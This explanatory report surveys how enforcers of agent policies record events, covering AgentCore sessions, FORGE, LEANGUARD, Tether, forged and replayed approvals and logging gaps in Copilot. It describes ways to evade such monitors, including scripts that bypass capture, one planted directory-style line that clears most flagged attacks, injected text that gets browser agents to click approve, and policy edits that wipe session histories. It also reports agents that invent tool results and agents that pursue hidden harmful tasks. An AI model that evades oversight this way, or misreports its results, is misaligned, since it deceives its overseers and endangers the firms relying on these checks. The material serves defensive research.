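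Separating callers can also keep a genuine approval out of the agent's history. Suppose the finance manager logs in to the gateway under her own name and approves the payment to Weber using the employee's session ID. By the documented rules, the engine records her approval in a different session from the agent's and blocks the agent's payment. The approval has to arrive as the result of a call made under the employee's identity, for example through a tool that asks the manager and returns her answer. The engine can then identify which tool answered, but it has to rely on that tool to have asked the right person. AWS also notes that counting approvals cannot establish that they came from different people, so a rule requiring two approvals does not guarantee two approvers.

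Other divisions depend on where the customer's systems run:

- When a request passes through two gateways, the session ID goes with it, but each gateway applies its own policies. Every temporal condition must also restrict itself to events from the current gateway. It follows that a confidential read through one gateway cannot block a message sent through another.
- Temporal policies do not control requests between a gateway and a Runtime in different AWS accounts or Regions, the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its cloud.
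- If a request passes through a component outside AgentCore, such as another company's gateway, the customer must write code that forwards the token. AWS states that temporal policies enforce access only when the token travels along the whole chain.

A component that drops the token does not necessarily cause a harmful action, because a request without a session ID fails. A component that replaces the lost ID with a new one is more dangerous, because the request succeeds and the engine evaluates it against an empty history.

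### The 24-hour limit and policy changes

A condition can look back at most 24 hours, and AgentCore deletes older events, so the engine cannot enforce a weekly spending cap or honor a month-long approval. A session expires after 24 hours without activity, but one in regular use can last longer. If an agent reads a confidential file at 9:00 on Monday and keeps working in the same session, the read no longer counts after 9:00 on Tuesday. The confidentiality rule then allows the agent to send an outside message, even though the agent may still have the file's contents in its notes.

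A history can also end early if a customer adds or updates a temporal policy. The engine then invalidates all its active sessions, and the next request in any of them fails with an error. AWS says this is because the recorded events no longer match the current rules. The application has to open a new session and resend the request.

Failing the request is a safe response to the policy change, but the new session starts with no history. People have to repeat approvals they gave before the change, spending totals return to zero, and the engine has no record of earlier confidential reads. Someone with permission to edit policies can therefore reset every session on the engine with a small, otherwise harmless update. A customer could reduce the risk by changing policies when no agents are working and discarding the agents' stored context before they start again.

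### Running Dogwood outside AgentCore

Anyone can download Dogwood, but the public code is only a reference interpreter for trying out the language. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) likewise describes it as non-production software. InfoQ reports that the repository lists what a production user must supply:

- trusted timestamps and authenticated events
- consistent names for fields and actions
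- durable storage for the event history
- a log of decisions
- strict separation between the histories of different tenants, the customers who share a system
- a policy for how long to keep histories, which may contain sensitive data

Most of these requirements guard against the misdated, forged, missing and misfiled events described in the previous section. AgentCore handles much of this work itself. It orders events by its own timestamps, stores them, logs decisions and separates authenticated callers.

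In October 2026 Amazon released Strands Box, which applies Dogwood on a developer's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it confines an agent and sends its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, which all write to one event history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether a shell command or a Python script read the file. However, if the developer gives the agent direct access to a file, the history omits reads of that file. The user also has to trust the software that interprets the agent's commands. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who worked on the design, acknowledges that a bug in that software could let an agent bypass the policy.

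## Does the enforcer see every action the agent takes?

An enforcer can judge an action only if it receives the action as an event. Otherwise it cannot block the action, and the action is also missing from the history used for every later decision. Suppose the supplier-payment agent also has a tool for running shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs on a computer. It runs a script that reads the firm's confidential salary file and posts the contents to an outside server. If the harness records only that the agent started a script, the history contains no confidential read and no outside message. The confidentiality rule then stops neither the upload nor an ordinary email to an outsider ten minutes later.

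### What the proofs assume

The formal guarantees of FORGE and LEANGUARD both depend on coverage. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee holds only with complete mediation and a faithful record. The salary script breaks both conditions because its upload bypasses the monitor and its read leaves no fact in the record.

Whether the conditions hold depends on where FORGE's code sits. It covers calls to the language model, common libraries for web requests, and the point where the harness hands calls to tools. FORGE guarantees nothing about channels this code doesn't cover. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of raw network connections opened by the agent's code.

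Palumbo and colleagues call extra links in FORGE's record of influences between events conservative because they can only cause more blocking, whereas a missing link means the policy is checked against an incomplete history. This is true for rules that prohibit calls, but if a rule permits a call that depends on an approval, an extra link could connect the call to an approval given for something else, and FORGE would wrongly allow it.

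LEANGUARD's guarantee covers the evaluator, the part that applies the rules to the history. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, that for every history the evaluator returns "true" exactly when that history satisfies the rule. This includes incomplete histories, so the evaluator is also correct when it lets a message out because the salary read is missing from the history. For the guarantee to apply to what the agent actually did, LEANGUARD too needs complete mediation, and the code that turns the application's data into facts must represent that data accurately. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns free conversation into a record of consent.

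In their tests, neither FORGE nor LEANGUARD checked the agent's written replies. In FORGE's strongest AgentDojo configuration, 0.2% of attacks still took effect, all of them through the agent's final answer. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that cause harm through the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LEANGUARD and 41.0% without it.

LEANGUARD handles shell commands safely by blocking tools whose effects it cannot determine. Such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped in DTap's attack episodes. This restriction is probably acceptable for a customer-service agent, but a coding agent can't do much work without a shell.

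### Where to capture events

Developers can capture an agent's events in the harness, at a gateway, or in the operating system of the computer running the agent. The table shows what each place would record for the salary script and an ordinary payment.

| Place of capture | Salary script | Payment to Weber through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The command that started the script | The payee, the amount, the bank's reply and the manager's approval in the chat |
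| Gateway | Nothing, if the shell runs outside the gateway | The payee, the amount and the bank's reply |
| Operating system | The file read and the outgoing connection | An encrypted connection |

The harness has the most context, because the conversation and the tool calls both pass through it. But once it starts another program, it normally receives only that program's output, which for the salary script could be just "done".

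A gateway is harder for the agent to tamper with because it runs elsewhere. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates each call into an operation, a resource and the data fields involved. The paper assumes complete mediation, meaning that no call can bypass the gateway. Removing a tool from the list shown to the agent is not enough if the agent can still call it. The gateway must also deny any call it cannot translate, unless that path is controlled some other way. The prototype handles complete web requests and responses. Streamed responses would need separate treatment, as would several message types in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

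In this design, only the gateway holds the password or key for the firm's systems, so a script that bypasses the gateway cannot log in to them. The salary upload would still work, however, because posting a file to an outside server doesn't require that password or key.

A gateway that handles every call can still miss information that an agent works out for itself. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with simulated business systems. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. But in four final answers, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value that the gateway had withheld. The agent never read that value, so even a complete event history would not contain a read of it.

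Monitoring at the operating system works whatever programming language the agent uses, because every program normally has to make a request, known as a system call, to open a file or a network connection. The salary script's read and upload would both appear. But system calls reveal little about what an action is for. A payment to Weber looks much like any other encrypted connection, and the manager's approval is only text in a program's memory. An approval rule therefore needs events from the harness or a gateway, while a confidentiality rule for an agent that runs its own code needs events from the operating system.

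### How Tether tries out a command

It is hard to predict a command's effects from its text, and running the command to find out may already cause harm. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes a system that runs each command where most of its effects can still be undone. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not send out the company's server inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The enforcer should allow the first upload and block the second, although the two commands are identical.

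For each command, Tether goes through these steps:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. It traces the command's system calls, including those of any programs the command starts, and follows data that one program passes to another.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and notes its destination and, where possible, its contents.
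4. Tether translates the trace into a few kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. A program that reads one file and writes another counts as having copied it. If a program prints something after reading a file, Tether counts the file as read by the agent.
5. It checks each action against the policy and updates its labels. The copy in the example gives the report the inventory's label, "Sensitive".
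6. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards the changes and drops any requests it still holds.

When Tether holds a request, it decides whether to forward it based on the trace up to that point, because the program may need the reply before it can continue. Tether can discard the file changes afterwards, but it can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

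Tether's history consists mainly of labels, one for each file and one for what the agent has read so far. A label survives any number of copies, so moving the inventory through several temporary files doesn't help an attacker. According to Sistla and colleagues, rules over an event log can follow a chain of copies only for a fixed number of steps. But labels cannot fully replace an event log, because they contain no approvals or running totals. Tether therefore cannot apply the approval rule or the spending cap.

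System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not whether the data it wrote came from the files it read, so Tether assumes that it did. If the script only counted the rows in the salary file and wrote down the total, Tether would treat that total as salary data. Like a forged confidential read in the earlier table, this mistake can block a harmless message but cannot let out a confidential one.

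### What Tether's results cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one.

| Benchmark | Attack runs blocked (recall) | Harmless runs blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
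| Both | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

Auto Mode is a language model that reviews commands in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On the same runs, with its default rules, it blocked 91.6% of the attack runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. It missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour was not visible from the command line, such as the salary script.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from contacting undeclared servers. A user might well want to know about these 57 actions. The other 17 came from reads of secret files. For instance, the agent searched every file on the machine for a word, which opened the secret files too, and Tether blocked what followed.

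The 100% applies only to runs "in scope". Sistla and colleagues counted a run as in scope if every action ran in the foreground, could be captured, and had a meaning that Tether models. They therefore left out the runs in which capture might have failed, and the figure measures how well Tether decides when it has the events. They excluded:

- Background processes. The tracing stops when the main command ends, so a program that keeps running afterwards could act unobserved.
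- Databases. Tether does not track which data goes into a database or comes out of it.
- Semantic attacks, such as writing malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit. The system calls are the same as for good code.
- Runs they could not replay, for example because they could not imitate an outside service the run depended on.

These exclusions cover a large share of the runs. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require someone or something to judge content, which no formal monitor does. In another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively, Tether could intervene only with a stricter policy that prohibits background processes and database access. That policy would prevent unobserved actions but also stop harmless work that needs a database.

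The false-positive rate may also be higher on unfamiliar tasks. To write the policy, the team had a language model propose rules, tested them on benchmark runs, and revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs.

Sistla and colleagues also tested how accurately Tether captures actions. A program generated random sequences of file operations, worked out the correct decision for each, and carried them out through randomly chosen mechanisms, such as a copy command or a chain of several programs. If Tether's decision differed from the correct one, it had probably recorded an action incorrectly or missed it. The team also had an AI agent try to break the policy in a simple test environment, using only actions in scope. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps the agent found. One gap involved hard links, which give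 a file a second name.

Tether blocks access to shared memory and to a Linux interface called io_uring, because programs can use either to move data without the usual read and write calls. It can read the contents of encrypted web traffic only for the services it imitates in tests. For other services, it can identify only the destination.

### Why benchmarks contain so few approvals

Better capture does not help if the event never happens. Kekatos and colleagues checked what three collections of recorded agent runs contain: AgentDojo; STAC, whose attacks consist of calls that each look harmless; and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of runs or records with each kind of information.

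| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State of the system | None | None | None |

AgentDojo's approvals are missing because the user has no chance to give them, so better logging would not recover them. In every AgentDojo run checked, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. None of the benchmark's 68 tools asks for approval either. An approval responds to an action the agent has already proposed, so an opening message that tells the agent to pay Weber does not count as one.

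STAC's users write an average of 2.6 messages per run, so they could approve actions during a run. Kekatos and colleagues searched these messages for words granting permission and found them in 39 of 483 runs. The permission came before the harmful step, when it could have affected a rule's decision, in only 3 runs. STAC's attacks work by reaching that step without going back to the user.

By comparison, τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Its users write about seven messages per run. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before the agent made a change, and each time the user was replying to a message in which the agent had made no tool call. Agents' records can therefore contain approvals if the user has a chance to give them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used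 to test whether an approval rule stops attacks.

None of τ-bench's 26 tools is for approval. All 1,039 permissions were given in conversation, so a gateway that records only tool calls would have missed them all. The harness could record them, but it would also have to determine whether "fine, go ahead" refers to this refund or to an earlier question. LEANGUARD's proof doesn't cover this step of converting conversation into approval events. A separate approval tool, like the one in AWS's share-sale policy, avoids the problem.

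Kekatos and colleagues propose their twelve-field event format, listed in the first section, as a minimum for future benchmarks. Current benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and some of the objects and recipients. Besides the times, approvals and states missing from the table, they lack session IDs and the label for how much to trust an event's origin. The harness could record all of these with little overhead when the agent calls a tool. The format has no field for an amount, though, so a spending cap would need an extra field or a comparison of the account's balance before and after each transfer.

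The paper measured what each field contributes by adding information step by step to AgentDojo's banking runs. Adding the recipient made the rule for payments more selective, as the first section described. Rules that need approvals or times could not be tested, because 1,545 runs contained neither, so a good score on AgentDojo does not yet show that an enforcer handles approvals correctly. The paper also planted false payee details, which showed that a field can be present but contain false information.

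### Gaps in production logs

Logs in commercial products have also omitted documented events. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened it. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, as he recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

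Copilot did leave a log entry, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes it as empty, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that it lacked the file's name. An auditor could find that someone had used Copilot, but not that Copilot had opened the salary file. For a confidentiality rule, this is as bad as having no entry, because there is no file name for the rule to match.

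Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. Office 365 IT Pros then tried a similar request and found the files listed in the log. But Microsoft also told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, so a firm reading its log from before the fix would have had no warning that file names might be missing. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already presented the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online.

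These accounts concern a log that people consult afterwards, and none describes an enforcer that relied on it. They also don't show how often file names went missing in ordinary use, although Korman first found the fault by accident. The case is relevant to enforcement because the wording of a request determined whether the file's name appeared in the log. An instruction planted in an email could presumably have used the same wording.

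A second gap concerned changes to the agents themselves. In August 2025 researchers at the monitoring company Datadog built a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and performed actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. When they checked the log 24 hours later, four kinds of action were missing: changing how users log in to the agent, changing the settings for recording its conversations, sharing it, and publishing a new version (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). Someone with editing rights could have removed the login, turned off the recording, published the new version and then questioned the agent anonymously, without leaving a record of any of these steps.

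Any firm can run Datadog's test on its own agents by performing a known set of actions, through scripts and background processes as well as tools, and checking that each one appears in the history. One test isn't enough, because logging can fail again after a repair. Microsoft repaired the logging, and in October all four kinds of action appeared, but in November the changes to login and recording settings were missing again. When Datadog Security Labs published its findings in March 2026, those two were still not appearing consistently, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

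## Can someone write false events into the history?

A history can contain events that never happened, or real events linked to the wrong person, action or time. One forged approval is enough to get a payment past the approval rule. How someone could add such an entry, and how to stop them, depends on which part of the system they can write to.

| Who writes the false event | How it gets in | Main defence |
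|---|---|---|
| An outsider whose text reaches the agent | The enforcer mistakes text in an email or web page for a record | Accept a value only from the answer to a trusted lookup |
| The agent or its harness | The harness logs a result or approval that exists only in the agent's text | Take results and approvals from the system that issued them |
| Another user of the same session | One person's confirmation counts as another's | Tie each event to a signed-in account |
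| An operator with access to storage | The operator adds or changes an entry directly | Have approvers sign with a key the operator does not hold |

### One planted line

An outsider can add false events without access to the stored history if the enforcer builds part of that history from text the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on their banking rule from the first section, which flags a payment unless the payee is already known. Their program counted an account as known if its number had appeared earlier in the run with the label "recipient" or "sender", as it would in a list of past transactions. Their similar rule for AgentDojo's workspace suite, a set of office tasks, flags an email unless an earlier tool result listed the recipient in a directory field, such as a contact or a meeting participant.

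On GPT-4o's recorded runs, the banking rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and the workspace rule flagged 203 of 518. The team then added one line naming the attacker's account or address to the text of each flagged run and reapplied the rules. When the line looked like a directory entry, the rules no longer flagged 379 of the 403 banking runs (94%) and 201 of the 203 workspace runs (99%). Presenting the entry as quoted or forwarded text worked equally well. Every run stayed flagged when the line was an ordinary sentence or gave the account number in an unusual format, because the program did not recognise either as a record.

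One line would therefore cut the share of successful attacks that the rule flags from 70% to about 4% in banking, and from 39% to less than 1% in workspace.

The planted line changed the monitor's verdict but had no effect on the model. The test used recordings in which GPT-4o had already made the attacker's payment, and the model was not run again. The line resembles a bank record and contains no instruction, so a filter that searches incoming text for instructions might miss it.

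### Accepting only the answer to a lookup

An obvious repair is to accept account numbers and addresses only from tool results. The workspace rule already did this, and the planted line still cleared 99% of its runs because the line was itself a forged tool result. Kekatos and colleagues instead relied on the fact that a genuine result answers a call. Their repaired rule treats a payee p as known only if the agent issued some lookup t and p came back in the answer:

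known(p) ↔ ONCE (lookup(t) AND NEXT result(t, p))

NEXT refers to the step that follows the lookup. The planted line answers no lookup, so the rule ignores it.

With the repaired rule, the line cleared no runs in either suite. The rules still flagged 403 banking attacks and 203 workspace attacks, and they flagged the same number of harmless runs as before, 6 of 25 in banking and 5 of 46 in workspace.

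These results cover only the kinds of line the team tested. An attacker who can also forge the lookup call, or who controls the tool that answers it, can still get an account accepted. The team proposed three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. The team could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

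A genuine tool answer can also contain text written by an outsider. If reading the inbox counts as a lookup, an account number that an outsider sent by email will appear in the answer to a call the agent really made. The enforcer therefore needs a list of which tools, and which fields in their answers, count as authoritative.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that includes such a list. In its main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The application names one field of the company directory as the source of Alice's address, and the enforcer compares the email's recipient with the address in that field. If a later lookup returns a conflicting address, the enforcer stops accepting either address. It also checks which call produced the text in the email's body, so identical text from another tool does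 not count.

Even with these checks, the enforcer will accept a wrong address from a compromised directory. The basic rule for the body also checks only the last step. If the agent runs the approved tool on an attacker's document instead of the report, the result passes unless another rule specifies where the tool's input must come from.

### Two rules with the same score

Kekatos and colleagues measured what each kind of information adds to the banking rule:

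| Information the rule uses | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks that one planted line clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| The action and the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| The action, the payee and the lookup that returned the payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The rules in the last two rows have identical scores on the original recordings. They differ only when a value looks like a record but is not the result of any lookup, and no such case in the recordings changes the score. A developer comparing the two rules on these runs would have no reason to choose the safer one.

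A tester can only tell such rules apart by planting false entries and checking whether the decisions change. Approvals and times need to be falsified too. If every approval in the test data is genuine, an enforcer that checks who gave it will score the same as one that does not.

### Confirmations and grants

An agent can produce a false event without any attacker. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that state invented results after a tool fails, and proposes using ordinary code to compare the values in an agent's answer with the real tool output. An earlier version of this check asked a second language model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. A harness can keep invented results out of the history by recording each tool's output directly instead of the agent's account of it, although a harness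 can also write false records itself.

Approvals are harder to check because they often reach the harness as plain text in a conversation. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a forged user approval can survive when a coding agent's harness summarises its history, because the summarising model cannot check whether the user really gave it. An enforcer should therefore read approvals from the original events, not from a summary.

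*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes a confirmation, which is a "yes" collected by the agent's own interface, from a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. This server is a separate service that can ask the user directly, for example through a notification on their phone. Under the draft, a confirmation alone does not authorize the agent, which must obtain a grant before it uses a protected system.

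### The case of email tx-23

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example whose result depends on this distinction. A firm's document agent reads files and emails them. The firm's policy, P-7, covers every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. Before each such email goes out, a signed-in person must have approved a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. The paper uses records invented for teaching, so the example shows how the check works, not how often such emails occur.

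Three systems keep records of the agent's emails. The table compares two emails from March 2026.

| Record | tx-19, sent on 4 March | tx-23, sent on 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Names no grant, but contains a confirmation from the chat interface |
| Authorization server's log | The user approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | Contains no grant for this email |
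| Mail gateway's log | Delivered at 10:02:15 with the same attachment hash | Delivered to press@example.net with the same attachment hash |
| Result | Complies with P-7 | Violates P-7 |

The agent's log lists a user for both emails, but for tx-23 it shows only that the chat interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. Someone reading only that log might think a person had approved both emails. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, and the server never issued one. This conclusion depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved the email.

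The example is an audit after the event, but the choice of record would also change an enforcer's decision. An enforcer that accepted the chat confirmation as an approval would have allowed tx-23, while one that checked the server for a grant with this recipient and attachment would have blocked it. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the mail gateway check for such a grant before delivery.

The team also proves that an auditor cannot establish compliance with such a policy unless an independent record shows the approval together with the details it covers. The proof compares two situations with identical records. In one, a person approved this recipient and this attachment. In the other, nobody did, but the agent's log contains the same confirmation. An auditor who reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both, so a verdict of "compliant" would be wrong in the second. The auditor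 can answer "undecidable", but an enforcer has to act, so it will either allow the email in both situations or block it in both.

The argument also applies if the server records an approval but leaves out the attachment, because the records would be the same whichever file the person approved.

The proof assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account holder. That assumption can fail when an agent operates the user's browser. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text planted in web pages could lead browser agents to press the approve button on consent pages.

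### Tying an approval to one action

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that takes place. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which link a payment code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

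The team built a gateway that works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call, and the gateway converts it into a standard description with every recipient, amount and other argument.
2. The gateway stores the description and computes its hash.
3. It shows the description to the user on their phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a value computed from the hash.
5. The gateway carries out the stored call. If the agent has changed an argument in the meantime, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses.

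In scripted tests with a simulated user, when an approval covered a whole run or session, attacks that changed a call after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time, but neither attack succeeded against the gateway.

Step 3 matters because an approval can be genuine and still misrepresent what the approver wanted. If the agent writes the description, it can leave out a second recipient. The team had 15 language models act as approvers for 23 harmful requests. The models refused 30% of the requests when they saw the agent's description. When they saw the gateway's description, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how often people would notice such changes.

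### Other users and operators

In some deployments, several people can write to the same session, as on an AWS gateway without authentication. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from an earlier red-team study, in which researchers attacked agents to find weaknesses. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, a non-owner of the agent. In the payment run, the employee who asked for the payment to Weber could likewise type "approved" into the chat. The approval rule should count only approvals from accounts on the list of people entitled to approve.

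An outsider may also be able to join a session. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, describes a flaw in one implementation of the Model Context Protocol that could let attackers hijack session IDs. If the enforcer identifies a session by its ID alone, a hijacker's events enter the victim's history. Also checking the caller's authenticated identity, as AgentCore does, keeps the two histories separate.

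An operator with access to storage can bypass all of these interfaces. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found that they store approvals as unsigned flags in the saved state of a run. They could measure how firmly an approval was tied to its action in eight approval mechanisms:

- Three resisted every attempt to change the action after approval.
- One resisted changes made through its normal interface, but not changes made directly in the saved session.
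- In four, a change to the saved conversation, a later piece of code or the request to resume the run could alter what the agent did.

If the approver's own device signs the approval, an operator can delete it but cannot forge one or change its payee. The operator can still edit unsigned entries in the log.

### Replayed approvals

A replayed approval is a genuine approval that someone uses again. The single-use approval rule is meant to prevent this. Systems commonly implement it by giving each approval an identifier and rejecting any identifier that has already appeared.

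*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is not enough. Suppose a user confirms a transfer of 500 dollars and the system issues a permission with identifier 1. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. The system would reject identifier 1, but it issues a new permission with identifier 2 for the same confirmation. The agent then transfers the money a second time, even though the user confirmed only one transfer and each permission was used only once.

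Agents often make such repeat requests. The team tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of unclear outcome. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call 4,036 times (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover to another agent or a restart. Every run included an unclear outcome, so repeat requests should be rarer in ordinary use.

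The team's system, CapLease, counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of uses of an identifier. It keeps one permanent record for each combination of action and confirmation, along with the number of uses allowed. If the agent asks again, CapLease returns the existing record. CapLease marks a use as taken before the call goes out, much as LEANGUARD reserves an approval, and sends the bank a fixed key with the payment. If the agent retries, the bank can recognise the key and return the earlier result without paying again. This allows legitimate retries that LEANGUARD's reservation would block.

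No duplicate payments got through in the tests. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the permanent record and not from any special kind of token. It also depends on three other conditions:

- The bank must honour the fixed key. Otherwise a retry after a crash can still pay twice.
- A confirmation must keep its identifier when the interface asks for it again, because one decision could otherwise create two records.
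- Nobody must be able to restore an older copy of the record. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier state of the run made a used approval valid again.

Counting how many times an approval is used does not show that it is genuine. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled outside evidence as coming from the user, 9,020 of their 9,584 security test cases (94%) ended in an unsafe action.

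### False times

An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten approval can be used, but the limit fails if the harness copies a false time from the agent's message.

The enforcer could ignore the stated time and record when the approval arrived. This prevents the agent from backdating or postdating an approval, but an old approval that someone resends would look new. It is safer for the authorization server to put the issue and expiry times in the signed grant, and for the enforcer to compare the expiry time with its own clock.

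Even if nobody tampers with the records, clocks that disagree can make events appear in the wrong order. In tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, the delivery would have appeared to come one second before the approval, and a compliant email would have looked like a violation. If the server's clock had been slow instead, an approval given just after delivery could have appeared to come before it. An enforcer can avoid comparing clocks by holding the email until it receives the approval, so that it knows the order directly.

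For the payment to Weber, an approval with the fields discussed so far might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The finance manager's signed-in account | Counting someone else's confirmation |
| Action and arguments | Transfer of 600 euros to Weber's account number | Using the approval for another payee or amount |
| Session | The run that handles the March invoice | Using the approval in another run |
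| Unique identifier and number of uses | Approval 4417, one use | Using the approval twice |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:02 to 11:02, by the server's clock | Using the approval after it has expired |
| Signature | From the manager's device or the authorization server | Forging or changing any of the other fields |

These fields describe the call, so they cannot cover everything the call causes. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a signed approval with similar fields on a coding agent. The approval did not stop an approved command from starting other programs with effects nobody had approved.

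## Can an enforcer tell that events are missing, and what should it do then?

A missing event leaves no entry for an enforcer to check against a signature or a trusted lookup, as it could with a false event. The enforcer can notice the omission only indirectly, for example from a skipped number in a sequence. Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running systems against formal rules, worked on incomplete records well before AI agents were common, but most of their tools monitor systems rather than enforce rules on them.

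### A small automaton with a gap

A monitor can apply a simple rule with an automaton, which consists of a few states and a list of the events that lead from one state to another. The single-use approval rule needs three states:

- Ready: there is an approval that no payment has used.
- Empty: there is no unused approval. The automaton starts here.
- Violated: a payment went through without an unused approval. The automaton never leaves this state.

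An approval leads from Empty to Ready, and a payment leads from Ready back to Empty. A payment in Empty leads to Violated.

Now suppose that one event is missing and the monitor can tell where. The missing event was either an approval or a payment. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, build monitors that keep every state consistent with the events received. Applied to this rule, their method gives:

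| Events received | Possible states at the gap | Possible states at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, gap, approval, payment | Ready or Empty | Empty | Complies |
| Approval, gap, payment | Ready or Empty | Empty or Violated | Unknown |
| Approval, gap, payment, payment | Ready or Empty | Violated | Violated |

A new approval after the gap removes the doubt, because it leads to Ready whatever the missing event was. Two payments in a row also remove it, because they always break this version of the rule. If only one payment follows the gap, the verdict depends on the missing event.

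Kushwaha and colleagues' monitor reports a violation only when Violated is the only state still possible, so it never raises a false alarm but misses some violations. They tested it on 26 programming rules with random sequences of 5 to 10 events, and they always told the monitor how many events it had missed. It caught 60% to 95% of the violations with the lightest losses, depending on the rule, and 15% to 71% with the heaviest.

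The same construction gives a monitor that reports a violation as soon as Violated is possible. This version misses no violations but raises false alarms. An enforcer that must never allow a forbidden action needs it.

### "Unknown" as a third answer

A rule language can include "unknown" as a truth value. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses a logic in which "false and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true, so a gap makes the verdict unknown only if the missing events could change it. A late event can settle an unknown verdict but cannot reverse a settled one, as in the log audits by Garg and colleagues.

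Many ordinary monitors also have an "unknown" verdict, but it means only that future events could still change the result. These monitors assume that they have received every past event. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that they treat a statement absent from the record as false. FORGE does the same under its closed-world assumption, described earlier. Ferrando and Malvone instead give each statement two forms, known to be true and known to be false, and a monitor that has received neither can answer "unknown".

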